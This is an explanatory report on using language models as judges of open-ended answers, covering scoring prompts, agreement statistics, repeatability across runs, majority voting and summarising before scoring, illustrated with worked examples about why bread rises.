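# Language models as judges of open-ended answers: repeatable scores, summarising before scoring, and agreement with human graders

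## How a language model grades an open-ended answer

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, each token depending on the text before it. Researchers now also use these models to grade text, most of it written by other models. The practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", and the grading model is the judge. Its main attraction is that it costs less than human grading. A summary or an explanation has no single correct wording, so a simple program cannot check it against an answer key, and human graders are slow and expensive. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for labelling by expert oncologists.

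### One grading call, from prompt to score

A language model might be asked to grade the answer "Yeast gives off gas and the dough holds the bubbles" to the question "Why does bread rise?" A script pastes the question and answer into a prompt with a rubric, which lists the criteria for each score. The rubric might give 5 for correctly explaining the gas, the dough that traps it and the oven that sets the dough, 4 for leaving out the oven, 3 for explaining only the gas, 2 for a partly right answer with a factual error, and 1 for anything else. The script can also add a reference answer for comparison, such as "Fermentation produces carbon dioxide, which the gluten traps until baking sets the crumb." *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a reference answer mainly for factual tasks, where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

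The judge then continues the prompt, following its instructions. In direct scoring, it writes only a number. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), for example, instructs the judge to give one integer from 0 to 100 "with no explanation". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has a template that instructs the judge to reason step by step before giving an integer from 1 to 10. For the bread answer, that output might read: "The answer names the gas and explains how the dough holds it, but leaves out the oven. Score: 4."

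Last, the script searches the output for the number. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, told the judge to put its rating in double square brackets so that a simple text search would find it. Judges do not always comply. In one of their tests, which asked for a choice between two answers, up to 3.8% of outputs from Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 had the wrong format, and none from GPT-4. (All three models are long out of date.)

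Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compress the whole operation into one line:

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the text under evaluation, C is the surrounding context (instructions, rubric, reference), ⊕ joins them, P is the model's probability distribution over possible continuations, and E is the resulting evaluation. The model generates the score as text, so a change anywhere in C can change E. Because the model usually samples from P, a second call with the same prompt can also produce a different score.

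Some methods read more out of P than a single number. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, noticed that judges nearly always give integers, even when the prompt asks for decimals, and that one integer often dominates. Many texts therefore tie. Their remedy is to weight each possible score s by the probability p(s) that the model assigns to it:

score = Σ p(s) × s

If the judge assigns 80% probability to a 4 and 20% to a 3, an answer scores 3.8, the weighted average. GPT-4 did not expose its probabilities at the time, so G-Eval estimated them from 20 sampled outputs. In one example, a summary of a football story named the pundit Paul Merson as the substitute instead of the midfielder Andros Townsend, and it scored 2.59 out of 5 for coherence.

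Judges commonly give one score for the whole answer, but grading each criterion separately is now common too. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which the judge takes one rubric criterion per call, writes a critique and returns true or false. The script then adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer met and divides by the total of the positive weights. If the bread rubric gave a weight of 2 to the gas, 2 to the dough and 1 to the oven, the answer above would score 4/5, or 0.8, because it meets the criteria for gas and dough. A criterion can also have a negative weight, to penalise something the answer should not contain.

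### Choosing between two answers

The methods described so far use pointwise scoring, in which the judge scores one answer at a time. In pairwise comparison, the prompt holds two answers to the same question, and the judge picks the better one or, if the prompt allows it, declares a tie. A preference alone doesn't show whether either answer is good. Gu and colleagues describe a four-way version that recovers a little of this information by separating "both good" from "both bad".

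That loss matters more for some purposes than for others. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes pairwise comparison as central to collecting preferences, and pointwise scoring as central to applications that need an absolute judgment, such as marking a student's solution against a reference answer. Pairwise comparison also takes more calls to the model. To compare 16 systems on one article, a pointwise judge needs 16 calls, while a pairwise judge needs 120 to cover every pair, or 240 if it judges each pair in both orders.

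A language model that compares two answers should usually judge them in both orders. Zheng and colleagues gave three judges pairs of very similar answers, then swapped the positions. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%, and most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. Zheng and colleagues therefore counted a win only when an answer won in both positions. Near-identical answers are a hard test, and newer judges may do better on it, but the precaution takes only one more judgement per pair.

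Pointwise scoring also has weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues expected it to miss subtle differences between two answers, and absolute scores to change more than pairwise results when the judge model is replaced. Gu and colleagues report that judges agree with people more on comparisons than on scores. Pointwise scoring is still the default in the rest of this report because most of the evidence on repeated grading and on summaries concerns it.

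### Why counting shared words fails

Before language models could grade, researchers mostly scored generated text by its overlap with a reference text. ROUGE, the standard measure for summaries, counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with one or more reference summaries. BLEU does something similar for translation.

Word matching can score a wrong answer above a correct one, as the bread question shows. The reference answer above has 13 words. The answer "Yeast gives off gas and the dough holds the bubbles" is correct but shares only two of them, both "the". The answer "Fermentation produces oxygen, which the gluten traps until baking sets the crumb" names the wrong gas but shares 11. Extra references help a little, but nobody can write down every acceptable answer. Some later measures, such as QuestEval, replace word matching with questions about the text.

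ROUGE can still agree well with human graders, depending on how they graded. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) points out that in some datasets people graded each summary by its similarity to a reference. ROUGE does well on those datasets because it also measures similarity to a reference. It agreed only weakly with people who graded the summaries directly.

### Repeating, agreeing and being right

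People who call a judge "reliable" may mean that it gives the same score when it grades the same answer again (repeatability), that a different judge would give the same score, or that human graders would. Evidence for one of these is often presented as evidence for another.

Zhang and colleagues measure repeatability by judging each item five times under the same configuration and averaging the agreement over the ten possible pairs of calls. They report "accuracy" separately, but their correct labels come from a majority vote of three stronger models, so high accuracy means agreement with those models and not necessarily with human graders.

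Language models can agree with each other much more often than they agree with people. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbot replies, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Claude agreed with each other 96% of the time when neither declared a tie. Each agreed with the human voters only 83 to 84% of the time, where coin-flipping would give 50%. Judges can share a mistake, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right. In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) likewise argues that high agreement among human graders shows that they apply a scheme uniformly, but that an oversimplified or biased scheme can also produce high agreement.

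The word "consistency" adds to the confusion because it has several meanings. In research on summaries, it usually means factual consistency, or whether the source supports the summary's claims, which is unrelated to repeatability. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) replaced "consistency" with "faithfulness" in its prompts, on the ground that "faithfulness" better represents this meaning. Zheng and colleagues use "consistency" for a verdict that stays the same when the answers swap positions.

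### Five answers, three judges

Here are five invented answers to the bread question, with scores from one human grader and three invented judges, to illustrate the statistics used in this field. The generous judge always scores one point above the human. The jargon-prone judge overrates technical vocabulary, so it scores answer B above answer C. The constant judge gives every answer a 4.

| Answer | Human | Generous | Jargon-prone | Constant |
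|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Because the oven is hot." | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B. "Fermentation produces oxygen, which the gluten traps until baking sets the crumb." | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| C. "Yeast gives off gas." | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| D. "Yeast gives off gas and the dough holds the bubbles." | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| E. "Carbon dioxide from the yeast stretches the dough." | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Repeatability needs several scores for the same answer. Suppose the jargon-prone judge grades answer C five times and gives 2, 3, 2, 2 and 3. The standard deviation is the typical distance of these scores from their mean:

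s = √( Σ(x − mean)² / (n − 1) )

The mean is 2.4 and s is 0.55, about half a point. The formula for s does not use human scores, and the constant judge gets the best possible result, an s of 0, on every answer.

Pearson's correlation, r, compares the judge's scores x with the human's scores y and measures how closely the pairs fall along a straight line:

r = Σ(x − mean of x)(y − mean of y) / √( Σ(x − mean of x)² × Σ(y − mean of y)² )

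Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1. A judge that scores every answer exactly one point higher than the human grader still gets a 1, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation. Spearman's correlation, ρ, applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores, with tied answers sharing the average of their ranks. It measures how closely the judge's ordering of the answers matches the human grader's, regardless of the size of the gaps between scores.

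Kendall's correlation, τ, also compares order, but pair by pair. A pair of answers is concordant if judge and human rank the same answer higher, and discordant if they rank the two in opposite orders. With no ties, τ is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Five answers make ten pairs. The jargon-prone judge agrees with the human on eight and disagrees on one (B against C), and both graders tie D and E. The common version for tied data, τ-b, leaves out the tied pair here and gives (8 − 1)/9, or 0.78.

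Correlation does not test whether the scores themselves match. The plainest test for that is the share of exact matches, but a judge can collect some of those by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed share of matches. P_e is the share expected if both graders kept their overall mix of scores but assigned them at random. The jargon-prone judge matches the human on three of five answers, so P_o is 0.6. P_e is 0.28, so κ is 0.32/0.72, or 0.44, where zero would mean agreement no better than chance.

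Plain kappa counts a one-point disagreement the same as a four-point one, while weighted kappa gives partial credit for near agreement. Weighted kappa equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, where disagreement grows with the distance between two scores. The quadratic version squares that distance, so large disagreements lower kappa far more than small ones.

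Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha differs in that it pools all the graders' scores to calculate D_e, as if the graders were interchangeable. It works with any number of graders and with missing scores, and it lets the analyst choose how to measure distance. The graders can also be repeated runs of one judge. *Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of judges that contradict themselves, uses alpha as its agreement metric. For two graders and unordered categories, alpha approaches Scott's pi in large samples. Scott's pi is a relative of Cohen's kappa that pools the scores in the same way as alpha, so James is slightly wrong to equate alpha with kappa in this case.

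For the three judges, with quadratic weights for kappa and squared distances for alpha, the results are these:

| Judge | Exact matches | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall (τ-b) | Kappa | Weighted kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 of 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.19 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Jargon-prone | 3 of 5 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Constant | 2 of 5 | undefined | undefined | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.21 |

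The choice between the generous judge and the jargon-prone one depends on the task. The generous judge ranks the answers perfectly but is poor at deciding which ones reach a pass mark of 4, because it wrongly passes answer C. The constant judge is useless for both tasks, despite its perfect repeatability and two exact matches. Its correlations are undefined because its scores never vary, which makes the formulas divide by zero.

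Real judges can also rank models well when their individual verdicts match people's poorly. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had 13 judge models mark nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions, with some models in both roles. One judge, Mistral 7B, had a Scott's pi of only 0.66 with the human graders, yet its ranking of the nine models correlated with theirs at 0.98. Simply checking whether the response contained the reference answer did about as well (0.64 and 0.99). The researchers also found that a judge could match people on more than 90% of individual answers and still give a model a total more than 10 points away from the human total. Open-ended answers are unlikely to be easier to judge, since trivia answers are short and nearly everyone agrees on them.

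### SummEval, the dataset behind many of the numbers

Much of what researchers know about how model judges compare with human graders comes from one collection of summaries. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) gathered summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail news articles from 16 systems, 1,600 in all. Three experts and five crowd workers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Coherence is how well the sentences build on one another, consistency is whether the source supports every statement, fluency is the quality of the individual sentences, and relevance is whether the summary picks out the important content.

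A summary can score well on one quality and badly on another. One summary, about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, contains the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it an average of 5.0 for factual consistency and 1.7 for fluency. The crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8, apparently because they treated the repetition as a factual problem.

Later studies mostly use the expert scores, but the human scores are less reliable than they look. In the first round, the experts' alpha was 0.41. They then reviewed their larger disagreements while seeing the other experts' scores, and alpha rose to 0.71. Some of that rise must come from experts moving towards each other's scores. Even at 0.71, a common rule of thumb is that data with an alpha between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions. The crowd workers' alpha was 0.49, slightly higher than the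 experts' in the first round, but their average scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025) reports that when annotators used the same four criteria in its team's earlier trials, their agreement with each other was roughly zero.

The factual consistency scores also cluster near the top of the scale, with all but three of the systems averaging above 4.6 out of 5. A judge that gives every summary a 5 will therefore often be right, but correlation won't reflect that. In *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023), GPT-4 gave a 5 for factual consistency to all 100 summaries from one system, so no correlation could be computed. The paper treats this as an extreme case of generosity, but GPT-4 was nearly right, since the experts' own average for that system was 4.96.

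Correlations on SummEval also depend on the level at which they are computed. A study can correlate a metric's scores with human scores across the 16 summaries of each article and average the results (sample level), across all 1,600 summaries at once (dataset level), or across the 16 systems' average scores (system level). Averaging each system's scores over 100 articles removes most of the noise, so system-level correlations tend to be much higher. For ROUGE-1, which counts single words, *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* reports Spearman correlations with human scores for factual consistency of 0.15 at sample level, 0.14 at dataset level and 0.74 at system level, all on the same summaries.

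The choice of coefficient also affects the result. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* reports dataset-level correlations for ROUGE-1, averaged over the four qualities, of 0.21 by Pearson, 0.18 by Spearman and 0.13 by Kendall, so a Kendall figure from one paper is hard to compare with a Pearson figure from another. Ties can also distort the comparison. When Liu and colleagues replaced their probability-weighted GPT-4 scores with plain integers, the average Kendall correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.45 while Spearman fell from 0.51 to 0.50. They attribute the rise to the extra ties and warn against reading it as better judging. Counting exact matches is little help here, because the human score is usually an average of three experts' scores, such as 2.7, which a judge that gives integers cannot match.

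The systems that wrote SummEval's 1,600 summaries date from 2017 to 2019, and current models write far better summaries with fewer obvious faults. A judge that can tell good summaries from bad ones in SummEval may be less accurate at telling a good summary from a slightly better one.

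## Does the same judge give the same score twice?

A language model judge does not reliably give the same score twice. It may give an answer 4 out of 5, then give it a 3 a minute later from the same prompt. Judges repeat their scores almost every time on clear cases, but on close ones some are little more consistent than chance. Repeating the call and pooling the results removes much of the randomness, but it doesn't correct errors that a judge makes every time.

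### Where the variation comes from

Most of it comes from sampling, the random draw of each token from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how far the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If a token has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. At temperature 0 the formula breaks down, and the software simply takes the likeliest token.

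Suppose a judge writes only a number, with a 60% probability of a 4, 30% of a 3 and 10% of a 5 at temperature 1. Two calls then give the same score only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2%, and two calls match 65% of the time. At temperature 0, the score is always 4, even though the model's underlying probability of a 4 is still only 60%, so repeated scores no longer show the uncertainty.

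A judge that reasons before it scores draws hundreds of tokens instead of one, and each depends on the ones before. With the bread answer "Yeast gives off gas and the dough holds the bubbles", one run might start with what the answer gets right and arrive at a 4. Another might start by noting that the answer leaves out the oven, add that it never names carbon dioxide, and arrive at a 3. However, *Rating Roulette* found that telling judges to think step by step barely changed their overall repeatability.

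A judge's scores can still vary at temperature 0. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Companies that serve models process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. When two tokens are almost tied for most likely, a difference that small can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different word.

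The model itself may change over longer periods. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, warn that providers update the models behind their services, sometimes without announcing it. They ran all their tests within five weeks and did not measure these changes.

### How often verdicts and scores change

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge two good answers to each of 29 tasks. The tasks covered ten categories, such as writing, coding and ethics. Each model compared each pair of answers 50 times and also scored each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10, all at temperature 1.

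For the comparisons, Yagubyan reports a flip rate, the share of a question's 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one. It averaged 13.6%, but few questions were near the average. The medians were 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and the verdict never changed on around three in ten questions. The flip rate was above 20% on 28% of questions, and the highest was 56%. A rate above 50% is possible because the judge could also declare a tie.

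On a question with a flip rate of 14% and no ties, two runs disagree whenever exactly one of them departs from the usual verdict, which happens 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). Yagubyan takes the average to mean that about one in seven verdicts would change on a second run, which is therefore too low. But Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, so verdicts should be steadier where one answer is plainly better.

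Lowering the temperature to 0, in ten further trials per question, reduced the average flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. One question still had a flip rate of 50%. Yagubyan thinks the remaining flips probably come from rounding and batching on OpenAI's servers, but did not test this. They could also come from the order of the answers. The main experiment shuffled the two answers from trial to trial, and if the temperature-0 trials did the same, a deterministic judge that always preferred the first answer would flip about half the time.

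Repeated pointwise scores for the same answer also varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.6, so a single score has a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. The average gap between the two answers to a question was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. If one answer gets an 8 and the other a 9, from one call each, that is therefore weak evidence that the second answer is better.

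Yagubyan estimates that 45% of the variation in these scores was noise from repeated calls and 55% reflected differences between questions. The share of noise would be smaller with a more varied set of answers, because nearly all of these were good, with averages above 9 out of 10, and so differed little in quality. The figure of 0.6 might be worse with a more varied set, though, because a score of 5 has more room to move upwards than a score of 9.

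*Rating Roulette* used fewer repeats but far more material. It ran three judges three times each at a temperature of 0.6: Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3 32B. On SummaC, a collection of summaries that people have labelled as factually consistent or inconsistent with their sources, Krippendorff's alpha between each judge's own runs was 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79, in that order. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two chatbots' replies in a short conversation, it was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Even Qwen3, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of the MT-Bench items.

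The SummaC prompt may partly explain the low figures there. Judges had to count missing key points as factual inconsistencies, a rule that is hard to apply to summaries because they all leave things out. A judge that has to decide each time how much omission is too much will probably score the same summary differently from one run to the next.

On SummEval, the news summaries described earlier, the DeepSeek and Qwen judges were fairly steady on coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges had very low alphas for fluency. Their fluency scores may still have varied little between runs. When nearly every summary gets the same score, chance alone produces very little disagreement, so a few mismatches are enough to lower alpha sharply. For example, if a judge gives one of two labels 95% of the time, two runs should match 90.5% of the time by chance, so an actual match rate of 90% produces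 an alpha just below zero.

These results don't show that models are less consistent than people, because none of the three datasets has repeated judgments from the same person. SummEval and MT-Bench do contain judgments from several people on the same text. On MT-Bench, alpha was 0.48 between different people and 0.56 between Qwen3's repeated judgments, but these aren't comparable, since the first reflects disagreement between people and the second reflects one judge's randomness. A fair comparison would have a person grade the same answers again a month later.

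### Steady and wrong

Norman and colleagues tested the repeatability of 17 judges, released between 2024 and early 2026, on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, which has 350 items labelled for objective correctness. They ran each judge three to five times at temperature 0, with built-in reasoning switched off or limited where the provider allowed it. They also disabled caching, because a server that returns a stored reply would make any judge look perfectly consistent. Finally, they swapped the order of the two answers and counted how often the verdict changed.

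The average alpha across runs was 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, far higher than in *Rating Roulette*. The lower temperature probably explains much of the gap, but the two studies also used different models and prompts and treated reasoning differently. No judge reached 1 on either benchmark, so some variation remained even at temperature 0.

Six of the 17 show how little repeatability can reveal about the quality of the verdicts:

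| Judge | Alpha across runs, MT-Bench | Verdict changes after swap, MT-Bench | Alpha across runs, JudgeBench | Verdict changes after swap, JudgeBench | Kappa with correct labels, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.979 | 36.7% | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.915 | 21.9% | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.978 | 2.0% | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.974 | 2.2% | 0.875 |
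| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 0.933 | 10.5% | 0.606 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 0.878 | 15.6% | 0.715 |

Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was the most repeatable of all 17 judges on both benchmarks. However, its MT-Bench verdicts changed more often than any other judge's when the two answers were swapped, and more than a third of its JudgeBench verdicts depended on the order. Repeating a pair in the same order cannot reveal this, because a judge that favours one position will favour it each time. MiniMax M2.7 was the least repeatable judge on MT-Bench, but it matched the correct labels on JudgeBench much better than Qwen did.

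This combination of high repeatability and strong position bias is to be expected if the two have separate causes, though Norman and colleagues call it a paradox. Better judges, as measured by kappa, do tend to be more repeatable. Across the 17 judges, the Spearman correlation between kappa and repeatability on JudgeBench is about 0.37, or about 0.62 without Qwen 3 8B. That model is a bad enough exception that nobody should choose a judge on repeatability alone. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs, along with a swap test and a comparison with human or correct labels.

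### What averaging removes

The effect of repeating a pointwise score follows from a short calculation. Write the score from run i as

x_i = t + b + e_i

where t is the right score, b is the judge's bias on this answer (the part of its error that is the same in every run), and e_i is the random part, which averages zero and has variance σ². The average of n runs is then t + b + ē, where ē is the average of the random parts. Its mean squared error is

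E[(b + ē)²] = b² + 2b·E[ē] + E[ē²] = b² + σ²/n

The middle term is zero because the random errors average zero. The errors are independent, so their variances add and the sum of n errors has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which makes the last term σ²/n. Averaging n runs therefore divides the random term by n and leaves the bias term unchanged.

In five runs, the jargon-prone judge from the earlier example gave answer C, "Yeast gives off gas", scores of 2, 3, 2, 2 and 3. The mean is 2.4 and the variance is 0.30. If the human's score of 3 is right and these five runs are typical, the bias is −0.6 and its square is 0.36.

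| Runs averaged | Bias squared | Variance ÷ runs | Mean squared error | Typical error (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.003 | 0.363 | 0.60 |

Averaging five runs reduces the typical error from 0.81 to 0.65 points, and adding another 95 runs reduces it by only 0.05 more. For an unbiased judge with the same variance, the error would fall from 0.55 to 0.24 with five runs and to 0.05 with a hundred.

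Bias here means a judge's error on one answer, and it can be large even if the judge is neither generous nor harsh overall. In the table of five bread answers, the jargon-prone judge scored B one point too high and C one point too low, so its average error was zero. An analyst who checked only the average would miss both errors, and repeating the scoring any number of times would not put B and C in the right order.

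The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, so averaging adds little at temperature 0, where the runs are nearly identical. Temperature 0 always takes the likeliest score, while averaging estimates the mean of all the scores the judge might give. For the judge that put 60% on a 4, 30% on a 3 and 10% on a 5, temperature 0 gives 4 and the average of many runs is about 3.8. The probability-weighted score that Liu and colleagues use in G-Eval gives the same 3.8 without repeated runs, if the provider reveals the probabilities.

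Another way to get several scores is to have the judge score several criteria. *Making LLM Graders Consistent*, a short forum post, proposes a fixed list of a dozen or two criteria, each scored from 1 to 10, ideally in separate calls, and then averaged. It argues that even somewhat arbitrary criteria will make the grade steadier, and that their quality matters mainly for accuracy. The post has no data, but the formula supports the first claim as long as the errors on different criteria are mostly independent. Poor criteria could still give a very repeatable grade that measures the wrong thing. A fair test would compare this method with an average of the same number of plain scores, which would also be steadier than a single score.

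### Majority votes

Verdicts such as "A is better" or "inconsistent" can't be averaged, so researchers usually take the most common one. This makes the judge's usual verdict on an item more likely to be the final one, whether it is right or wrong. If a judge picks the right one of two verdicts 70% of the time on an item, a majority of five independent votes is right 84% of the time. If it picks the right one only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 32% of the time, and adding more votes lowers that figure further. Whether voting raises accuracy over a whole dataset depends on how many items of each kind it contains.

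An early test found little benefit from pooling a judge's repeated verdicts. It appears in the survey that condensed judging into a one-line formula, under the name "Summarize by Multiple Rounds", though the method pools verdicts and doesn't summarise text. The judge was GPT-3.5-turbo, and the main test used 2,553 pairs of answers with human preferences. The survey recommends the majority of five runs over their mean or best score. However, the majority and the mean each agreed with people 54.7% of the time, the same as a single run, and the best score agreed 52.0% of the time.

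The majority verdict was slightly more consistent when the two answers were swapped, staying the same 70.1% of the time, against 68.8% for a single run. On six small tests of other biases, with 24 to 34 items each, the majority beat a single run on three and lost on two, by one or two items each time. The mean did worse than a single run on five of the six. These results are weak evidence for preferring one kind of pooling to another. The experiment also ran at temperature 0, so there was little randomness for pooling to remove. The poor result for the best score is easier to explain, since taking the highest of several noisy scores favours answers whose scores vary more between runs.

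*Rating Roulette* gives a better test because its judges sampled at a temperature of 0.6. It scores the judges against SummaC's human labels using balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones, so guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | Single run (average) | Majority of three | Sampling switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
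| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Voting added between 1.2 and 2.5 points. Switching sampling off lowered accuracy by 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 points compared with an average single run, but none of these losses was larger than the standard deviation between runs. This is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that switching sampling off harms accuracy. A judge without sampling seems about as accurate as one ordinary run, but it lacks the gain from voting. Choosing a stronger judge made a much larger difference than voting or switching sampling off, as one run of Qwen3 beat three votes from Llama by 18 points.

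Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested voting on much longer texts. Their judges decided whether each text met a single criterion. The texts were research reports, averaging 7,100 tokens, and step-by-step records of AI coding agents at work, averaging 49,400 tokens. Human annotators had labelled every case twice and settled their disagreements. The voting test used six judge models and a fifth of the data. Repeated votes from one judge improved accuracy on both kinds of text, more so on the coding records, and most of the gain came within the first three to five votes. Peng and colleagues explain that the errors remaining after that are ones the judge makes consistently.

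Yagubyan arrives at a larger number. To see how many votes a stable verdict needs, he drew random subsets of the trials and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. One vote matched 86.6% of the time, three votes reached about 90%, and 11 votes reached 95%. These averages hide a wide split. For the 14 questions with flip rates below 10%, three votes were enough for 95%. For the other 15, it took 15 votes to reach 90%, and even 50 did not reach 95%. (The abstract mentions the 15 votes right after the 95% target, but they belong to the 90% one.)

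Close questions need many votes because a small lean is hard to detect. If a judge prefers answer A 55% of the time, a majority of 11 votes picks A only 63% of the time, and it takes about 270 votes to pick it 95% of the time. That many votes are rarely worth paying for, because a 55 to 45 split indicates almost no difference between the answers. Reporting a tie is more informative than naming a winner.

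This also helps explain why three to five votes were enough for Peng and colleagues but not for Yagubyan. Peng and colleagues measured how often the vote agreed with people, while Yagubyan measured how often it matched the judge's own long-run verdict. His experiment had no human or correct labels, so it can't show that 11 votes give an accurate verdict. The 13.6 verdicts per 100 that he calls "incorrect" are only known to differ from the majority.

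More votes from the same judge can't fix its consistent errors, but a different judge might. Peng and colleagues compared the mistakes of three of the strongest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that on average only 16% of them overlapped on the research reports and 21% on the coding records. Many of the errors therefore come from the particular judge rather than the text. However, weaker models can make a mixed panel less accurate than its strongest member alone. In the survey's test, two panels of three models agreed with people 57.7% and 58.2% of the time, which was more than GPT-3.5-turbo alone but less than the 61.5% that GPT-4-turbo, a member of both panels, scored by itself.

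For comparing whole systems, it is often better to grade more answers once than fewer answers repeatedly. Suppose a researcher can make 200 calls to the judge to estimate a system's average score, and the scores vary as they did in Yagubyan's data, with a variance of 0.36 between runs and about 0.44 between questions. Grading 200 different answers once gives a standard error of √(0.80/200), or 0.06 points. Grading 40 answers five times each gives √(0.44/40 + 0.36/200), or 0.11, because repeats don't reduce the error from sampling only 40 questions. Repeats are more useful when the decision concerns one particular answer, such as an exam script near the pass mark.

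## Does summarising before scoring help?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a judge gives steadier scores when it summarises an answer first. The nearest studies measured agreement with people instead. In one, GPT-4o judged search results about as well from a short summary as from the full text, and in two others, judges of very long texts did better when given less text. Summarising may not make scores more repeatable, because a model's summary can change from one run to the next, just as its score can.

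### Three different procedures

"Summarise, then score" can mean three things. In the simplest version, the judge summarises the answer and scores it in one response, with the full answer still in the prompt. In the second, one call writes a summary and a separate call scores that summary without seeing the original answer. The third applies when a judge checks a text against a source, such as a summary against the report it covers. Here, a script shortens the source and leaves the judged text whole.

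Suppose a student answers the question "Why does bread rise?" in 300 words. The student writes that fermentation produces oxygen, that the dough traps it and that the oven sets the dough, then writes 200 words on the history of baking. Under the rubric from the first section, the answer deserves a 2 because it is partly right but contains a factual error.

A separate call might summarise this answer as "Yeast produces gas, which the dough traps until baking sets it." A judge that sees only the summary would give it a 5. The summary has removed the padding, which helps if the judge tends to reward length, but it has also corrected the student's mistake. Summarising can also remove the student's tone and caveats such as "in most doughs", or introduce an error that would lose the student marks.

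A judge that summarises and scores in one response can still catch the detail about oxygen, because the whole answer is in the prompt. Writing the summary first might help it focus on the main claims, but a summary that makes the answer sound better than it is could also raise the score. Any padding stays in the prompt too, so this method protects less against a preference for long answers than scoring from the summary alone.

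Shortening the source leaves the judged text unchanged, including its errors, caveats and tone, but it can remove evidence. For example, the judged text might be a summary of a baking manual which mentions that salt slows yeast. If the shortened manual omits the page on salt, that true statement looks invented.

### A summary adds its own randomness

The earlier calculation of how much of a judge's random error averaging removes treated that error as a single quantity. When answers are summarised before scoring, the error has two sources, because the model can write a different summary each time and the judge can give the same summary a different score.

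Let S be the score and Z the summary. Write m(Z) for the average score the judge would give from summary Z, and μ for the average over all the summaries the model might write. Any score's distance from μ then splits into two parts:

S − μ = (S − m(Z)) + (m(Z) − μ)

Squaring both sides and averaging gives two squared terms and a cross term. The cross term is zero, because S − m(Z) averages zero for any given summary. The result is the law of total variance:

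Var(S) = E[Var(S | Z)] + Var(E[S | Z])

The first term on the right is the variance of scores for the same summary, averaged over summaries. The second is the variance of the average score across summaries.

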